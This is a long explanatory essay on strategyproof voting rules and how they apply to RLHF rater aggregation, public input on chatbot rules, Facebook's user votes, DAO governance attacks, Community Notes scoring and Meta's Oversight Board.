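With only two options the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option that the voter likes less. But somebody has to pick the two options, and that person has a lot of power, as the chair of the delegates' vote showed. The town could also draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since a ballot either decides everything or has no effect. But a plan that 1 per cent of residents rank first would win one time in a hundred.

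More expressive ballots don't remove the incentive to misreport preferences, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers ballots of any form, including scores. If residents score each plan from 0 to 10, someone whose favourite is sure to lose can still gain by giving their second choice 10 points instead of the 7 they think it deserves.

The theorem shows only that lying would sometimes help a voter, not that it often would. Ben knew how the other two delegates would vote, and his one vote in three could change the result. One resident among 10,000 seldom has either advantage. Even a strategyproof rule wouldn't stop bribery, false identities or agenda control.

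### Why the median rewards honesty

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking at all. For some decisions that isn't realistic, and honest voting becomes possible.

Suppose the council asks five residents how many of the 100 units to spend on flood forecasts. Dan wants 20, Eve 30, Fay 40, Gus 50 and Hal 90. If the council takes the average, the forecasts get 46 units. Dan can pull that down to 42 by asking for 0, and Hal can raise it to 48 by asking for 100.

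If the council takes the median, the forecasts get 40 units, which is what Fay asked for. Dan wants less, but he can't lower the median, because any number up to 40 leaves it unchanged and a higher number would raise it. Gus and Hal want more, and for the same reason they can't raise it.

This works when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each resident has an ideal amount and likes the amount less as it rises above or falls below that ideal. If Dan's ideal is 20, for example, he must prefer 40 to 90.

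Hal might break this condition. Suppose he thinks forecasts are useless with fewer than 60 units, and would rather give the time to tutoring if they can't have 60. He then prefers 30 units to 40. If he asks for 0 instead of 90, the five numbers become 0, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the median falls to 30, so he gains by misreporting.

With single-peaked preferences, the median also resists some collusion. Dan and Eve can't lower the result together, because both are already below it. They would need Fay, who has no reason to help unless they pay her. False identities are a greater danger. If Dan registered two invented residents who each asked for 0, the median would drop from 40 to 30.

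The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a council can add fixed ballots without giving anyone a reason to lie. Two extra ballots for 60 units would raise the median from 40 to 50, which might suit a council that wants to lean towards flood safety. With six, the rule would still be strategyproof, but only because the result would be 60 whatever the five residents reported.

### Why it fails when services compete

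The council has to divide its computing time among three services, and the obvious approach is to take a median for each.

| Resident | Forecasts | Buses | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Eve | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Fay | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Gus | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Hal | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Everyone's numbers add up to 100, but the medians add up to 90. The council could scale all three up in proportion, which would give 44.4 units to forecasts and 27.8 each to buses and tutoring. But scaling gives Fay a reason to lie. If she asks for 33 units of forecasts, 33 of buses and 34 of tutoring, the medians become 33, 25 and 25. After scaling, forecasts get 39.8 units and buses and tutoring get 30.1 each, which is almost the split she wanted.

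Fay gains because the services share one total, so her number for forecasts also affects what the buses and the tutor receive. An honest answer about forecasts alone is therefore no longer her best answer. More complex versions of the median produce budgets that add up to 100 and remain strategyproof, but they need stronger assumptions about how residents compare budgets.

### Rating a chatbot's answers is also a vote

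People who rate a chatbot's answers may not think of themselves as voters, but their ratings help to decide how it treats everyone else. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means a stronger prediction.
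3. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The standard formula for the second step gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A, with score *a*, to answer B, with score *b*:

*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73 per cent of the time.

Developers who pool the ratings apply a voting rule, whether or not they intend to. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

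Suppose three raters compare every pair among four answers. Two rank the cautious answer first, then the blunt one, the rambling one and the wrong one. The third prefers the blunt answer to the cautious one but otherwise agrees, and can lie by ranking the cautious answer last.

| Answer | Points if all are honest | Points if the third rater lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 6 |
| Blunt | 7 | 7 |
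| Rambling | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

A chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer would now be blunt, although two of the three raters preferred caution. The third rater had to claim that a wrong answer was better than a cautious one, but risked nothing by doing so because the wrong answer was never going to win.

### How much damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied raters who are willing to lie to influence the finished model. They proved that such raters can manipulate two recent methods designed for raters who disagree. One method aims for the highest average benefit across raters, and the other protects whichever rater benefits least.

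In one of their examples, one rater values only brevity and a second values only warmth. A balanced answer is worth 0.5 points to each rater, while a curt answer is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. The balanced answer has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so it should win. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, their reported score for the balanced answer drops to zero and its total falls to 0.5. The curt answer then wins, and the second rater gets nothing.

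The damage can be far worse than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under the method that maximises average benefit, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case reduce the group's benefit from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. In their proof, one rater strongly disagrees with everybody else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to no one, perhaps a turn of phrase that happens to appear in the answers this rater likes. The proof needs only one unlucky case, so it doesn't show how much harm a rater could do to a commercial chatbot. The rater would have to know which feature to exaggerate, and developers could look for ratings that differ sharply from everyone else's.

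Making the method strategyproof can also greatly reduce its benefit. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit, which is 20 per cent for five raters. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed answers. In some cases, either approach suits almost nobody. More ratings wouldn't help, because the rule itself causes the loss.

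### A median for raters

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that is nearly strategyproof:

1. Estimate separately how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' values.
3. Choose the model that does best on the most pessimistic medians that the margins of error allow.

Exaggeration achieves little here for the same reason that Dan gained nothing by asking for 0. Raters can still gain slightly, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The guaranteed limit on that gain shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons between answers, halving when the number of comparisons quadruples.

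The price appears in the guarantee about quality. With *d* features, *k* raters and *n* comparisons per rater, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The first term arises because a median can differ from the average, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from errors in the estimates and grows with the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term steady. These are upper limits, so actual losses may be smaller, but a method that requires more comparisons from each person as the group grows is awkward for a provider with millions of users.

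The proof also assumes that developers can adjust each feature independently. That may be roughly true of a chatbot's warmth and brevity, but not of the town's budget, where more forecasts mean fewer buses or less tutoring. The remedy therefore has the same problem there as the three medians.

### When ordinary RLHF is strategyproof

Ordinary RLHF pools all the ratings without regard to who gave them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that it becomes a strategyproof voting rule under these conditions:

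- each person's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features;
- raters never choose by mistake or at random;
- the questions in training come in the same proportions as the questions in use.

In this model, the AI chooses between two answers at a time and may give either, with some probability. Everyone's expected benefit is the same as under a lottery that draws a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater prefers. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the cautious answer, the lottery gives it 70 per cent of the time. Raters can't gain by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an answer, because only which answer they pick counts. Picking falsely raises the chance of the answer they like less.

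This reasoning did not apply to the rater who ranked the cautious answer last, because that chatbot always gave the highest-scoring of four answers, so a small change in points could change every reply. In the lottery, the same dishonest ranking would have made the chatbot give wrong answers instead of cautious ones slightly more often, leaving the rater worse off.

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from preferences that are already known, while Kleine Buening and colleagues consider how to learn them from a limited number of noisy choices. Real raters make mistakes, and developers can't be sure what users will ask, so a provider can't cite Wojtowicz and colleagues' newer result as proof that its ratings are safe from manipulation.

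A lottery among raters can also harm people because it ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose 99 raters mildly enjoy jokes about illness, and one who is seriously ill finds them very upsetting. The lottery allows the jokes 99 per cent of the time, however much the hundredth rater suffers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from ignoring strength of feeling has no upper limit.

They found no such extreme pattern in four sets of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, accident dilemmas for self-driving cars and chatbot answers. The lottery lost only a limited part of the possible benefit. But among the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers, RLHF left some worse off than a model that picked answers at random would have. Setting a minimum benefit for each person prevented this but lowered the average benefit.

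The lottery's results also depend heavily on who is recruited. If a company takes 80 of its 100 raters from one country, raters from that country decide 80 per cent of the draws. This happens even when everyone reports honestly, so no strategyproof rule would correct it.

### Public votes on an AI's rules

Three projects have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the oldest, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey about the company's Model Spec. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues) compares several voting methods on a platform named Inclusive.AI.

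| | Collective Constitutional AI | Collective alignment | Inclusive.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 114 US internet users |
| Their task | Vote on short rules and suggest more | Rank four answers to each prompt | Divide tokens among four options |
| Method of combining votes | Favour rules that both opinion groups support | Compare rankings with the existing Model Spec, then hold an internal review | Weighted or quadratic voting |
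| Who set the questions | Researchers wrote 21 starting rules, and participants added others | OpenAI | Researchers, after pilot studies |
| Result | A research model | New wording in the Model Spec | No reported change to a model |

**Collective Constitutional AI** gave participants the most control over the questions. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each proposed rule and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, for example, because training on a list of principles couldn't give the model the means to do so.

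Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each rule's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A rule with 80 per cent support in both groups scores 0.64, while one with 95 and 65 per cent scores 0.62, so the method rewards agreement between the groups. The final cut-off was 0.723, so even if everyone in one group agreed with a rule, about 28 per cent of the other could block it by withholding their agreement.

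This protects a minority from being outvoted on every rule, but it isn't strategyproof. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring rules, stopping at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so participants could help a favourite rule by voting against others they found acceptable. They had little reason to do so in a research exercise but would have more if the result governed a product.

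Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and access for disabled people more. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. No test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. The participants also had no say in which principle should take priority when two conflicted. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

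**OpenAI's survey** gave participants less control. The company chose prompts on sensitive subjects, generated four answers to each and asked people to rank them, but did not have people vote on the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review.

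According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the announcement, one adopted change clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of which politician or party it concerns. OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that many participants wanted more political content tailored to individuals, but OpenAI cited the risk of targeting people on a large scale. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research.

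OpenAI had a reasonable case for caution about political targeting, because participants considered each prompt on its own and nobody asked them what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. But that was a flaw in the ballot, which OpenAI wrote. The company also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI said that it was less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy. The highest levels contain the rules that no user can switch off. Public input therefore had the least influence on rules that users can change only collectively, and more on defaults that many users could already adjust for themselves.

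*CoVal*, a data release from OpenAI (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), describes another task in the same survey, in which participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers averaged the ratings, so anyone could pull the result in their direction by exaggerating, as Dan did with the average for flood forecasts. With about 17 people per prompt, a person who reported 10 instead of 3 would raise a criterion's average by about 0.4 points.

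Criteria that participants wrote themselves were easier still to inflate, because only their author rated them. In the full version of the data, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. One person's 10 for their own idea therefore has a weight of 10, almost the same as the 10.2 for an average of 5 from 17 people. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly by average rating, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offer both versions as research tools, not as rules for OpenAI's models.

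**Inclusive.AI** was smaller and had a narrower subject. Participants read an AI summary of a clip from a 2020 US presidential debate, discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, and voted on how to improve such summaries. They could keep the current model or ask for more specific facts, a way for users to give feedback, or analysis of the speakers' emotions. Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned them to weighted voting, in which people spread their tokens as they like, or quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for an option takes more tokens than the last. Within each method, members of some groups had equal numbers of tokens, while in other groups a fifth of the members held 80 per cent of the tokens.

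Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influenced the outcome. Yet "more specific facts" received the largest average share of people's tokens in all four groups, between 33 and 43 per cent. These averages count every participant equally, so they don't show which option won once large token holders' extra weight was included. With 27 to 30 people in each group, modest differences could also be due to chance.

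An earlier experiment on the same platform offers better evidence that people vote differently under different rules. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues asked people how an image generator should deal with stereotypes. In a round with 102 participants, the option of using more information about the user received 15 to 16 per cent of tokens under quadratic voting and 25 to 28 per cent under ranked voting. A provider can therefore influence the result by choosing the voting method, even if it doesn't change the options.

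Most participants in the debate experiment were satisfied with the process, but some doubted that developers would act on their votes. Sharma and colleagues suggest government guidelines and later audits to check that developers do. No voting rule can settle that doubt, because even honest ballots are only advice unless the provider has committed in advance to carrying out the result.

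## Platform governance: votes, token holdings, notes and appeals

Facebook once promised to carry out its users' votes. In February 2009 it revised its terms of service and seemed to claim a permanent licence to whatever people uploaded. It restored the old terms after an uproar (MediaPost, *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS*). Facebook (2009) then promised users "an unprecedented role" in deciding its future policies, and held three votes before it withdrew the promise in December 2012.

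### Facebook's three votes

Facebook put a proposed change to a user vote if the change drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). The result was binding if more than 30 per cent of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

In Facebook's first vote, nearly three-quarters of voters supported the company's new documents, which specified that users own their information (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). In June 2012, 297,883 of 342,632 voters preferred the existing rules (Benton Institute, *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*), but Facebook adopted its new ones anyway.

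In December 2012, Facebook users voted on a set of changes that included an end to voting. Schrage, the company's head of communications, reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* that 589,141 of 668,872 voters wanted to keep the existing documents. Facebook adopted the changes the day after the vote closed.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 million | 900 million | 1 billion |
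| Votes needed for a binding result | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Share preferring the existing rules | About 25% | 87% | 88% |

Critics thought Facebook had designed the votes to fail. Researchers called the first one "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. Schaeffer (2012), in *Your Voice–Your Vote?*, complained that Facebook notified only the 2 million followers of its governance page about the June 2012 vote. Voters also had to find the differences between two long legal documents themselves. eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper* reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, objected to the quorum and the one-week voting period.

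Facebook said that hardly anyone wanted to vote, and that the 7,000-comment trigger rewarded "the quantity of comments over their quality", as quoted in AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). The December vote partly supports the company's claim about turnout. Facebook emailed more than a billion users this time, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, but the number of voters only doubled, so poor publicity can't have been the main reason for the low turnout in June.

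By 2012 Facebook had good reason to expect that its user votes would not bind it. Turnout in the first vote had been a hundredth of what the rule required. The company's general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said then that it might lower the threshold, but it never did. Meanwhile the site grew fivefold, which made 7,000 comments easier to collect but added 240 million to the votes needed for a binding result. There is no proof that Facebook meant the quorum to be unreachable in 2009, and 30 per cent would be a low turnout in a national election.

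### What a quorum should count

Lowering the quorum a little wouldn't have helped, because even a quorum of 1 per cent would have required about 10 million votes in December 2012, or 15 times the number cast. Without any quorum, fewer than 600,000 people would have decided the rules for a billion. Most of those voters were probably sincere, but an organised group could easily win a vote that so few others notice.

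A turnout quorum also gives some opponents of a proposal a reason to stay at home. Suppose the imaginary town holds a referendum on moving ten units of computing time from forecasts to tutoring, with a quorum of 3,000 of its 10,000 residents. If 2,800 supporters and 500 opponents vote, the referendum is valid and tutoring wins. If the opponents all stay at home, turnout is 2,800 and the referendum fails. The rule fails the participation test because voting leaves the opponents worse off. Italian referendums to repeal a law need a turnout of 50 per cent, and politicians who want to keep the law often urge people not to vote.

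The town could instead require at least 1,500 votes in favour, and more in favour than against. Opponents would then gain nothing by abstaining, because only supporters count towards the minimum. On Facebook, people who liked the company's changes had no reason to vote, since the changes would go ahead if turnout was low. We therefore can't infer what most users thought from the 88 per cent of voters who opposed the changes in December 2012.

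When turnout is low and a large majority of voters reject a change, a provider with a billion users could put the same question to a random sample of all its users. A thousand replies would give a margin of error of about three percentage points, if those who replied resembled those who didn't. An organised campaign could trigger the survey, but it couldn't choose who answered it.

### Compound: votes that anyone can buy

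Facebook's voting quorum was too high for users to reach, while at Compound, an online lending platform, one participant nearly met the quorum alone.

Compound is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO's rules are computer programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, and its members change the rules or spend its money by voting. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the usual procedure:

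1. The DAO issues tokens that carry votes, usually one vote per token, and people can buy and sell them freely.
2. Holders use their votes themselves or delegate them to somebody else. Compound requires delegation, although holders may delegate to themselves.
3. Anyone with enough tokens can make a proposal.
4. After a delay, the software records how many votes everyone has, and voting begins.
5. If a majority votes in favour and the proposal meets the quorum, it passes. In many DAOs the software then carries it out without anyone's further approval.

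DAOs count tokens because they don't know who their members are, and one vote per account would let people gain votes by creating false identities. Spreading 1,000 tokens over 1,000 accounts gains nothing when every token has one vote, though it does gain votes under the quadratic rules that some DAOs use. But counting tokens also lets anyone with money buy votes openly.

In 2024 a large investor known as Humpy and an associated group, the Golden Boys, asked Compound to place some of its own tokens, called COMP, in an investment scheme that the group had created. They asked three times:

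- **Proposal 247**, in May, requested 92,000 COMP. The group cancelled it when votes against outnumbered votes in favour by more than seven to one, according to Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance ‘attack’ passes*.
- **Proposal 279**, in July, failed with 88 per cent of votes against it.
- **Proposal 289**, later that month, requested 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, or 52 per cent to 48.

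The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities Of DAOs* reports that five accounts had delegated more than 228,000 COMP, worth nearly $12 million, to the member who wrote the proposals. With that member's own tokens, this came to over 81 per cent of the 400,000 votes needed for a quorum, and nearly half of the votes that Proposal 289 eventually received. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, suspected that the group had timed the vote to fall mostly on a weekend, when fewer people would take part.

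Humpy denied trying to steal anything and pointed out that the scheme allowed only certain uses of the tokens, and that Compound's members would have to authorise each one. The group had also followed the voting rules, which let it accumulate votes and use them to send money to its own scheme without inventing voters or falsifying ballots.

Compound's team negotiated a reversal of the decision. The Golden Boys agreed to cancel Proposal 289 in exchange for Compound distributing 30 per cent of its current and future reserves to people who locked up their COMP. The team had leverage because a small group of keyholders could change the software. It said it might use that power to remove the proposer's votes or to issue a new token that excluded everyone who had voted in favour. The members who lost the vote therefore relied on the kind of central authority that DAOs are supposed to do without.

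### How common the problem is

Low participation makes such takeovers cheaper. The Defiant cites a study from the Complutense University of Madrid in which half of all DAOs had fewer than ten voters. In DAOs with 1,000 to 10,000 members, fewer than 1 per cent of members held more than half the voting power.

Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 real incidents and sorted the methods into four types, which occurred about equally often:

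- **Bribery**, which means paying for votes without buying the tokens. Delegates may be cheap to bribe, because they don't own the tokens that would lose value after a bad decision.
- **Token control**, which means buying, borrowing or already holding enough tokens to win.
- **Exploiting human behaviour**, for example when members don't read a proposal closely.
- **Exploiting flaws in the code.**

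The security audits that DAOs commission look mostly for flaws in the code. Compound's software counted the votes on Proposal 289 correctly, so an auditor could have found nothing wrong with it.

Two attacks on Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing investments, show how briefly an attacker needs to hold tokens. In November 2023 somebody bought tokens over ten hours, proposed to take control of the DAO's remaining funds, voted, and then sold the tokens. Members narrowly defeated the proposal. Six days later a second attacker bought more tokens, and this time the members didn't have enough votes. Their only defence was their own proposal, already under way, which would have locked everyone out of the funds permanently. The attacker settled for about $10,000.

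Large token holders also seem to be bad for an organisation's growth. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* analysed 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. When voting power was one standard deviation more concentrated, the value of deposited assets grew 3.9 percentage points more slowly per week. Growth was slowest when the largest holder had a medium-sized share of the tokens. Such a holder can swing a vote but owns too little of the organisation to suffer most of the resulting damage.

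DAOs that gave extra votes to people who locked up their tokens grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week than those that didn't. A lock makes it harder to buy votes, use them and then sell them. Such a large gap probably also reflects other differences between the two groups, although it was no smaller when the study compared similar DAOs.

If the imaginary town gave its residents votes they could sell, an insurance company could buy 2,000 votes before the decision on flood forecasts and sell them the next day. The town has a list of residents, so it doesn't need to make votes transferable. An AI company that knows its users only as accounts has fewer options, so tokens may look attractive to it.

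### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

X, formerly Twitter, uses a system called Community Notes to add corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write short notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Having the most votes isn't enough for a note to appear to everyone below the post; it needs support from raters who usually disagree. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

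Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the scoring model. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the average rating across the whole system.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, a position on a single scale, and *f*ₙ is the note's position on that scale. Their product is large when rater and note are on the same side.
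- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that remains once the model has accounted for everything else. X normally shows a note only if this number exceeds 0.40.

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for extreme values. The scale usually matches the division between left and right, even though nobody tells the software anyone's politics.

Suppose one camp of raters is at −0.5 on the scale and the other is at +0.5, and that *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.2 for every rater.

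| | Camp at −0.5 | Camp at +0.5 | All raters | Score *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 900 of 900 find it helpful | 0 of 100 find it helpful | 90% | 0.3 |
| Note B | 350 of 500 find it helpful | 350 of 500 find it helpful | 70% | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the model fits Note A perfectly by placing it at −1 on the scale and giving it a helpfulness score of 0.3. The prediction is then 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Another thousand supporters from the first camp would leave its helpfulness score at 0.3. X shows Note B rather than Note A, although Note A has higher approval. Anthropic's researchers used a simpler version of this idea when they kept only the rules that both of their opinion groups supported.

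### Slow notes, missing notes and notes by AI

Most notes on X never appear: of the 1.85 million that volunteers had written by January 2025, 7.9 per cent had the status needed for display and 88.1 per cent were waiting for more ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. It also cites a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. The think tank Demos found that notes were largely invisible to users during the British riots of summer 2024, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

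Meta's Community Notes has published few notes for its number of contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that 1.4 million contributors in the United States had produced just over 50,000 published notes in a year and a half. In the European Union, where Meta still pays professional fact-checkers, it labelled about 49 million pieces of content in 2025. Part of the difference arises because Meta's software copies fact-checkers' labels to duplicates of a post, whereas every duplicate needs its own note. Even so, fact-checkers are a far more effective route for people who want to correct a widely copied falsehood.

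Mündges cites a report that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Whoever runs those accounts has a lot of influence over which corrections people get to rate, but doesn't control which notes become visible, because each one still needs support from raters on both sides.

### Can a coordinated group beat the scoring?

Blocking a note is easier than getting one shown, because a note needs support from both camps and either one can withhold it. Mündges calls this a partisan veto. Truong and colleagues measured it by running X's published software on simulated raters whose true opinions they knew.

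When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes honestly, X's software withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. With a realistic pattern of ratings, in which most people rate few notes, it withheld more than 40 per cent in every condition tested, even though all the raters were still honest. Further tests added raters who marked down any note they thought helpful. X's software filters out raters who often disagree with the final result, and this worked while such raters were rare. When they made up about 12 per cent of all raters, the filter failed because they had shifted the result it compared them with, and the software withheld every helpful note.

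Controlling 12 per cent of all raters on X would be an enormous operation, but controlling the same share of raters in a small country or a language with few contributors could be much easier.

Getting a bad note shown takes more planning. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X's parent company, tested the core scoring model in simulations using historical data. They found that a coordinated group could make its accounts look like people with opposing views, then use their apparent agreement to push a minority of the weaker notes over the threshold. The model estimates a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so it cannot directly distinguish real opponents from people who have been rating as if they were opponents.

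X has several defences outside the core model. It looks for accounts that rate the same notes in the same way, and requires helpful ratings from both sides of the scale. After this research, it added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors for. If the score changes too much, X doesn't show the note. Attackers can't choose whom X asks, so they would need many more accounts to have the same effect. None of the simulations included all of these defences or showed how often attacks succeed on the live system.

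Outsiders could do this research because X publishes its code and ratings. Attackers can read them too, but X's engineers would have had less help if the code and ratings had been secret. When Truong and colleagues wrote in 2025, neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers access to their data or algorithms.

A delay of 26 hours would hardly matter for the town's monthly budget, but the veto would matter more. X can leave a note unpublished, whereas the town has to divide its 100 units. A failure to agree would presumably keep the existing split of 40, 35 and 25, which favors people who like the present budget. A single scale may also fit the town badly, since parents, bus riders and people who live by the river don't fall into two opposing camps.

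### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped holding votes on its rules. Since 2020, an Oversight Board of academics, journalists, civil society figures and others has heard appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta funds the Board through a trust, but the members decide the cases. This arrangement comes closer than most company procedures to meeting Philip Pettit's requirement that a separate body hear challenges.

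Users must appeal to Meta before they can appeal to the Oversight Board. The Board picks a small number of the cases people submit, favouring difficult ones that raise wider questions, and Meta can refer cases too. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* distinguishes three kinds of decision. A standard decision follows an in-depth review and includes recommendations. A summary decision covers a case in which Meta changed its mind after the Board had selected it, and an expedited decision deals with an emergency. All three bind Meta. MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board gave its first ruling on a permanently disabled account.

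Meta doesn't have to follow the Oversight Board's recommendations on Meta's general rules, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. A user who wins a case gets the post back, but Meta can keep the rule that led to its removal.

Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation and had answered 326 by the end of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts the share that it has committed to implementing, or to exploring the feasibility of implementing, at 80 per cent. That figure counts promises, and some of them are only promises to look into the matter. An appendix in which Meta tracks its progress gives a better idea of what happens next:

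| Status in the second half of 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

The appendix covers only 89 recommendations, so 21 out of 89 isn't the Board's overall success rate. Some completed changes matter to users, such as the more specific notices Meta now gives people, following the Board's guidance, when it removes content after a government report. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the share of people notified rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram over a year.

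### Who chooses the Board's questions

Meta's move to Community Notes shows the limits of the Oversight Board's advisory role. In January 2025 the company announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes. It didn't consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. Later that year it asked the Board for advice on a narrower question, which countries to leave out if it expanded the system abroad.

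The Oversight Board's March 2026 response to Meta, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, raises serious doubts about whether notes can deal with harmful misinformation, because so few appear and they appear so late. It advises Meta to exclude countries in crisis from the expansion and, at first, those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also recommends that, every six months during the initial expansion, Meta send the Board its criteria for choosing countries. The Board took no position on whether to replace fact-checkers, because Meta hadn't asked.

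In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), Meta described its response to the request for criteria as "implementing in part" and said it would discuss the reports' format with the Board. In September it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) said it had not yet received the first report and that risk factors it had warned about certainly existed in some of those countries. Meta could reply that it was only testing, as the Board had advised, and that no notes would be publicly visible during the tests.

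After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board also asked Meta to publish measures of how well its efforts to protect elections worked. In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still published only totals, such as the number of accounts it had removed (Oversight Board, 2026). By then Brazil was holding another presidential election, and Meta had mistakenly restricted the advertising accounts of a candidate, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

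European users can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent body under the European Union's Digital Services Act. This route handles many more cases. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. Platforms must engage with the process in good faith but can reject the body's decisions.

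### How far each system binds the provider

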